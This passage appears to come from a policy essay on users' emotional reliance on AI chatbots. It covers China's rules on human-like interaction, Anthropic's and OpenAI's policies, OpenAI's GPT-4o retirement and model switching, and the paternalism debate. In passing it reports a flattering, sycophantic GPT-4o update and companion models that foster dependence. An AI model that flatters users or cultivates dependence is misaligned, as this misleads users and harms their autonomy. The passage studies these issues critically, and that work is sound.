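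Authorities first issue warnings and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,500 to $15,000). Fines reach 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. A large company can easily afford these fines, so an order to stop the service is the more serious penalty. App stores can also refuse or remove a service that hasn't completed its assessment.

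### What happened when the Chinese rules took effect

The largest companies responded by closing features. Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026, and Qwen, which had about 166 million, announced in early July that they would shut down user-created characters. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. The rules ban virtual partners and relatives for minors but not for adults, and they leave providers to judge what counts as continuing emotional interaction. Just Security reports that all three companies dealt with this by removing the characters and keeping the general assistant.

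Users had about ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives and trained over years to speak in a familiar voice. Others were angry at losing what they saw as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents of young children were relieved. The rules require a provider to give notice, if it can, before ending a service, but they don't set a minimum notice period or require the provider to help users who are already attached.

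The companies used the power Lange describes in response to a rule meant to protect users from dependence. The reactions suggest that many people were attached, but they don't show whether anyone became less dependent afterwards. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to another of its apps, Maoxiang, which is built around chatting with characters, and smaller apps kept running. People who moved to one of these may have replaced one attachment with another.

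The rules would probably not have required changes to Ruth's chatbot, because they exempt question-answering tools, work assistants and educational services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Her reliance is also mostly instrumental, while Article 8 is about emotional dependence. People can also come to confide in a general assistant that wasn't designed for that, and Just Security notes that the rules have no clear way to classify such an assistant.

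The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) make related criticisms in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They think the rules define their key concepts poorly and use too simple a test of who is vulnerable, and they want regulators to consider a user's mental state as well. This would protect a depressed forty-year-old man, whom the special protections for children and the elderly leave out, but it would also require the provider to find out that he is depressed.

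### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

The companies' own policies cover more ordinary advice than most of these laws do, because the policies apply to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion chatbots.

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Under it, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it unless she has said that she wants to improve her own abilities, or Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in her interest. When a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other good sources of support. Under the constitution, people can also trust an AI much as they trust an encyclopaedia, provided that the AI is reliable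 and that their trust would change if it weren't.

The test of reflection resembles Christman's and, like his, often needs evidence from a long period, but Claude usually has much less evidence than that. If Ruth asks it in September whether to apply for a job, her question doesn't show whether she would endorse six months of asking Claude for advice. Claude could ask what she thinks before giving its view, which would inconvenience her very little if she was happy with the arrangement.

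OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In October 2025 the company added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages replies that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The assistant should support users' connections to the wider world even if they see it as a companion. The Model Spec also bars the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. The section on ties focuses more on relationships than Anthropic's test does. Under it, someone who would happily endorse a life with no company but ChatGPT's could still be a reason for concern. A theorist such as Brison would approve, though the document doesn't commit OpenAI to her account of autonomy.

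Both companies publish tests, but the tests measure something narrower than the policies describe. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. The estimate depends on what people typed, and it doesn't show how many were still attached the following week.

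OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT‑5 followed its policy on emotional reliance in 97% of a set of difficult test conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version, as judged by an automated grader. This is a large improvement in the model's replies, but the test did not measure how much users rely on the model. The new model could get a perfect score by encouraging Ruth to ring her friends every time she consults it, even if she keeps consulting it instead of ringing them. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, which will at least let developers see whether the replies get worse.

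Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, describe automated audits in which one model plays a user over several turns and another rates Claude's behaviour for faults such as sycophancy and encouraging delusions. A simulated user can press Claude for reassurance much harder than most people would, but has no real friendships that could suffer. The study of Claude's real conversations avoids that problem, but it couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next. Neither method can show whether users would, on reflection, endorse their reliance on Claude, which is the standard in Anthropic's constitution.

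Users usually can't enforce these policies. If a model falls short of them, the company can retrain or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT‑4o update, but the company decides when that is necessary.

### The rules side by side

The table compares what each rule judges with the evidence that would actually decide whether a company had complied.

| Rule | What it judges | Over what period | Evidence | Remedy |
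|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair informed decisions and cause significant harm | The technique when the system uses it; the harm as it builds up | How the system behaves, and its likely effects | Fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation | As above | The person's situation, the distorted behaviour and the harm | As above |
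| California, SB 243 | Disclosure, crisis protocols and safeguards for minors | One conversation, with a break reminder every three hours for known minors | Notices, protocols and replies | Lawsuits after a violation |
| New York, Article 47 | Disclosure and crisis protocols | One conversation, with a reminder every three hours | Notices, protocols and replies | Action by the attorney general |
| New York, Article 48 (from January 2027) | Twelve kinds of output to minors, including some uses of memory | Mostly one reply; the limit on memory spans sessions | Transcripts and age checks | Up to $25,000 per violation; deletion of data and models |
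| China's rules on human-like interaction | Inducing emotional dependence, damaging relationships, obstructing exit | The life of the service, with a reminder every two hours of continuous use | Providers' safety assessments, which have no heading for dependence | Correction, suspension, fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
| Anthropic's constitution | Whether the user would endorse her reliance on reflection | As long as the reliance lasts | Ratings of simulated and real conversations | Anthropic changes the model |
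| OpenAI's Model Spec | Replies that encourage isolation or emotional reliance | As long as the reliance lasts | Graded replies and weekly estimates of attachment | OpenAI changes the model |

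## Does judging a user's reliance justify overriding the user's choice?

Suppose Ruth's provider decided in October that she relied on its chatbot too much, and limited her to three personal questions a week. The provider might be right, but Ruth could still answer that she is an adult, the advice is good, and how she makes up her mind is her own business. The limit would be *paternalism*, which means interfering with a person's choice for their own good. Most people accept some paternalism, such as seat belt laws, but want a good reason before anyone does it to a competent adult.

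### The objection

Khader (2020) argues in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that constitutive accounts, which make good social conditions part of autonomy itself, expose oppressed people to unjustified paternalism. People usually object to coercion as a violation of autonomy. If oppressed people are less autonomous by definition, they have a weaker claim against coercion than the people who dominate them. Others also gain an excuse to take oppressed people's opinions less seriously. Coercion could even seem to increase their autonomy if it gave them new options.

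Khader also thinks that these accounts hide what people lose when someone else improves their options. In her example, Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair, wears expensive clothes and takes care to seem agreeable, because her colleagues then treat her as competent. Suppose she has come to enjoy these practices. Ending them might benefit women in the long run, but Lydia would lose something she cares about. A theorist who treats options and self-government as parts of one good can say that the new options make up for her loss, even if she never wanted them.

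Ruth isn't oppressed, but the argument also applies to users with few alternatives. A man who can't leave his flat without help may have fewer people to ask for advice than his neighbour. If having people to ask is part of autonomy, he is less autonomous than the neighbour before anyone has found out how he thinks. A company that accepted this would have less reason to respect his decision to confide in a chatbot, even though he would find the chatbot harder to replace than his neighbour would.

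Christman's objection to building an ideal into autonomy applies here too. As Khader reports it, some theorists make the options needed for their preferred life a condition of autonomy, so people who choose the "wrong" kind of life count as lacking autonomy. A theory that required close friendships would judge a contented hermit to lack autonomy, whether or not the hermit used a chatbot.

Uma Narayan prefers a minimal threshold for autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would count a choice as autonomous if a normal adult made it without serious cognitive or emotional impairment and without outright coercion. She discusses a community of women in India who live in seclusion and veil in public. They know that this restricts their education and movement, but they also value the standing it gives them. Khader adds that some of them depend on income from a shrine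 that attracts visitors partly because of the women's visible purity. An outsider who tried to free them from these practices could make them poorer.

Ruth easily passes Narayan's test, while a user in an acute crisis might not, so the test leaves room for emergency help. The encyclopedia, citing Holroyd's work on what constitutive accounts imply for intervention, suggests that a minimal test may suit questions about paternalism. But it adds that such a test overlooks subtler effects of social pressure. An evaluator could reasonably use Narayan's test to judge when a company may overrule Ruth. Because the test would be a poor guide to whether anything has gone wrong since March, the evaluator could use a richer theory for that question.

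### Three replies

Relational theorists can reply that finding someone's autonomy impaired doesn't by itself justify interference. A dentist may think that a patient's terror of needles is impairing his autonomy, but she still can't inject him against his will.

Khader responds that anyone who gives this reply must explain what protects the patient, if not his autonomy. Mackenzie appeals to the patient's rationality, and Stoljar to the idea of harm. Khader finds these answers ad hoc, because liberals usually say coercion is wrong because of its effect on autonomous lives. She also notes that Oshana accepts that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a competent person's autonomy.

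Stoljar also answers that women need the freedom to reject oppressive norms, but that nobody has to make them use it. Khader replies that some opportunities exist only if everyone has to cooperate. Clare Chambers, for example, supports banning breast implants so that women can escape the expectation of having large breasts. Someone could argue for limiting chatbots in a similar way. If Ruth's friends had all started taking their troubles to one, a limit on everyone's use might give her someone to talk to.

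The first reply still seems sound if it distinguishes basic autonomy from the ideal, since Ruth can fall short of the ideal without losing her standing to run her own affairs. Khader accepts that a two-level view is plausible, but she asks what we gain by calling good social conditions "autonomy" rather than "opportunities". We probably don't gain much. The important thing is that an evaluator never treats a low score on the ideal as permission to interfere.

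A second reply is to adopt a causal account, on which relationships only help or hinder a person's capacity for autonomy. Khader finds such views highly plausible. On this account, an evaluator can't rely on Ruth's lost friendships and has to find out how well she now thinks for herself. Isolated people are no longer less autonomous by definition, but a company might still use isolation as an easy substitute for assessing how well they think for themselves. Its software would then flag the man in the flat whichever theory the company preferred.

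The third reply is that the duties can fall on the provider. A rule against guilt-tripping users who say goodnight doesn't stop Ruth from doing anything she wants. But a duty on the provider can take away something users want. After China's rules on emotional dependence took effect, large companies removed characters that some adults had talked to for years. The reply works well for duties about how a provider gains a user's reliance, such as a duty not to manipulate her, but less well for duties about how much she may rely on the product, because the provider can comply only by restricting her.

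### What OpenAI did with GPT‑4o

OpenAI released GPT‑4o in May 2024. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT‑5 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT for most users, then brought it back within days after they protested. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

Between the two removals, OpenAI also began to override users' choice of model in some conversations. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that the head of ChatGPT confirmed this in September 2025. If a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, the system could switch models partway through, regardless of which one the user had selected.

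The switching looks paternalistic, assuming that OpenAI meant it to protect the users concerned, but the retirement doesn't, at least going by the reasons the company gave. OpenAI (2026) said that its newer models now had the warmth and creative help people had missed, that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT‑4o each day, and that retiring it would let the company concentrate on the models most people use. The announcement didn't mention dependence. Wu notes that OpenAI had earlier described GPT‑5 as reducing "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT‑4o, so concern about reliance may have played some part in the retirement.

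The 0.1% could still be about 800,000 people, going by ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025, though the number on any one day was probably smaller. The share was presumably higher among people who could choose GPT‑4o, since, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI had restored it for paying users.

### What attached users said

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o during GPT-4o's first removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. One user said of a companion called Rui that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes a child's plate away and claims to know what the child wants. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried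 all morning and asked to be able to choose the earlier model again.

Lai thinks that losing the choice turned private grievances into a protest about rights. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language about lost choice, such as "forced", 52% also made claims about rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. But 31 posts is a small sample, and people who write "forced" are probably already thinking about their rights.

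Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equal replacement. A smaller OpenAI model, GPT‑4o mini, sorted the posts.

Both collections consist of posts under a campaign's hashtag, so they show why people protested but not how typical the protesters were. Some users in communities of attached users preferred the new model. One of them wrote, in a survey reported in *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

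### Different standards, different complaints

Under the single-exchange standard, the switching is easier to criticise than the retirement. A user who picks GPT‑4o and gets another model halfway through hasn't agreed to confide in that other model, unless ChatGPT tells her about the change and she carries on. The retirement involved no deception, and a company doesn't generally have to keep selling something because people chose it. One user in Lai's study said, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to". That wish is understandable, but under an individual account of autonomy, OpenAI isn't clearly obliged to grant it.

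The pattern standard gives more support to a complaint about the retirement, because it treats a user's months of reliance as relevant. A doctor who thinks a patient has taken sleeping tablets for too long will usually reduce the dose gradually. Even if the doctor is right, stopping the tablets overnight would disregard the patient's dependence on them. In August 2025 OpenAI gave attached users almost no warning. One of them wrote of a companion named Hugh, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye". In 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice. If it had encouraged users' expectations, as Lange argues that companion providers do, it had more reason to take care in ending the service.

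The same standard supports the opposite complaint, that OpenAI should have acted sooner. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. This may be true of some users. But if a company treats a user's protest as a symptom of dependence, nothing she says can count in favour of leaving her alone. Khader has a similar worry about oppressed people. To judge the user fairly, the company would have to say beforehand what would show that the attachment was good for her, such as seeing more of her friends or coping well when the app is down.

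It is also unclear whether withdrawing a model reduces dependence. Lee and colleagues collected their data between the two removals and found that the changes to ChatGPT rarely ended people's relationships with their companions. Some people copied their records and instructions to Claude, Grok or Gemini, and one moved to a model running on their own computer. GPT‑4o also stayed available to software developers, although Wu reports that OpenAI soon withdrew the version that matched ChatGPT's and left an older one. Retiring a model would have done even less to reduce reliance like Ruth's, because she would have opened the same app the next day and asked the model's successor about the party.

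### The cost to privacy

A system can switch an emotional conversation to another model by assessing what the user is typing. To judge Ruth's reliance, it would have to connect what she wrote in March with what she wrote in September and rate how well she was running her life. Those conversations are also about her mother, her sister and the man she has been seeing, none of whom agreed to be part of the assessment. A chatbot with a memory may already store much of this material, but remembering that her mother is ill is different from recording that Ruth is isolated and can't decide things alone. An employer, or the other side in a custody case, might want to see that record.

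Monitoring can also make the evidence less reliable. One person in the study by Lee and colleagues used "glow" as a code word for "love" to avoid triggering ChatGPT's restrictions. Others added disclaimers saying they knew the relationship was a simulation. A provider reading those disclaimers couldn't tell whether people meant them or had learned to type them to avoid the restrictions.

Ruth's device could calculate how often she asks for advice and show the result only to her. The provider then couldn't use the result to restrict her, which she might consider an advantage.

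### Users whose reliance serves them

Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions. Eight mentioned, without being asked, that they were autistic or had ADHD, and many said this was a key reason the relationship worked for them. Six described past trauma. Five valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, and some said the companion helped them get on better with other people or, as one put it, "to be more social with humans".

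A system that looked for daily use, strong attachment and a preference for talking to an AI would probably flag several of these people. It might flag them even if their lives had improved, because it would be comparing them with people who find conversation easy. If it treated frequent use as a warning sign, it could also flag a blind user who asks an assistant to read her letters every day.

Cultural differences create another risk. A rater who valued independence could mistake deference to family for a lack of confidence, and an AI rater might not correct the mistake. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, cite research showing that ChatGPT tends to reflect American norms and values. A provider that used such a model to decide which friendships were healthy could apply an American standard to everyone.

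The interviews are weak evidence of how often such mistakes would happen, because Lee and colleagues recruited people from communities that support AI companionship, and participants reported the benefits themselves. Providers also should not exempt every disabled or isolated user from concern, since a chatbot will harm some of them. A provider should check whether its system wrongly flags these groups more often than others, and should ask a person about her life before restricting her.

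### Responses from mild to severe

How sure an evaluator has to be depends on what she proposes to do. The table ranks possible responses roughly by how much they interfere.

| Response | What the user may lose | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Show her own pattern to her | Very little, if she can turn it off and nobody else sees it | The figures are accurate and she can understand them. |
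| Change the design for everyone | Some speed and convenience | Trials show that people decide better or keep their skills, including disabled users. |
| Step in during particular conversations | The reply or model she chose | The system recognises these situations reliably, and its substitute helps. |
| Limit one user's access | Help she wants, perhaps when she most wants it | Her reliance harms her by her own standards, milder responses have failed, and the limit would leave her better off. |
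| Withdraw the product to prevent dependence | All access, including for people it helps | It does serious harm that milder changes can't prevent, and users have a workable way to move on. |

Showing Ruth her pattern needs the least evidence because she decides what it means. An assistant can tell her "You asked for advice on 30 personal questions this month, up from 10 in March" without implying that 30 is too many. Saying "You may be becoming dependent" does imply that, so it would need much better support.

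Buijsman and colleagues suggest design changes for AI systems that help professionals make decisions. One is to warn users when a case is unlike those the system learned from, so that they know when to question its answer. Buijsman and colleagues admit that evidence for such warnings is still lacking. Ruth's chatbot did something similar in March when it reminded her that it had heard only her side of the quarrel.

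Buijsman and colleagues also recommend giving people and AI separate roles. They cite a study of breast cancer screening in which a radiologist and an AI system assessed each patient independently, and either could refer her for further tests. The radiologist kept practising, and the screening became more sensitive. Ruth's chatbot could let her write down her own answer before it gave one. That might help her keep her skill at deciding, but it would be irritating if she only wanted to know what to wear to the party, so she should be able to turn it off. Buijsman and colleagues accept that losing some skills, such as writing code unaided, may not matter, and they worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values.

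Stepping in during a conversation is easiest to justify in an emergency. If a user says she is about to kill herself, even someone who accepts Narayan's threshold can support a change in how the chatbot responds. But in an ordinary conversation about a break-up, the provider would need to show that the substitute reply helps people more than the original, and should tell them when it makes the switch. Some people in the study by Lee and colleagues found the cold redirections distressing.

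How much evidence a limit needs depends a great deal on who sets it. If Ruth asks the app to refuse personal questions after ten at night, she is like a gambler who asks a casino not to let him in. The provider needs little evidence beyond her request, as long as she made it freely and can change her mind after a reasonable delay. To impose a limit she doesn't want, the provider needs strong evidence about her in particular, and her tripled dependency score wouldn't be enough. She should also be able to see the evidence and challenge it.

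Withdrawing a product affects people who were never at risk, so a provider that withdraws one to prevent dependence should first show that milder measures won't work. A provider that retires a model for business reasons doesn't need to prove the model was harmful, but it still has to consider the people who depend on it. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. Before setting the retirement date, OpenAI could also have asked some of the people who still used GPT‑4o every day how long they would need.
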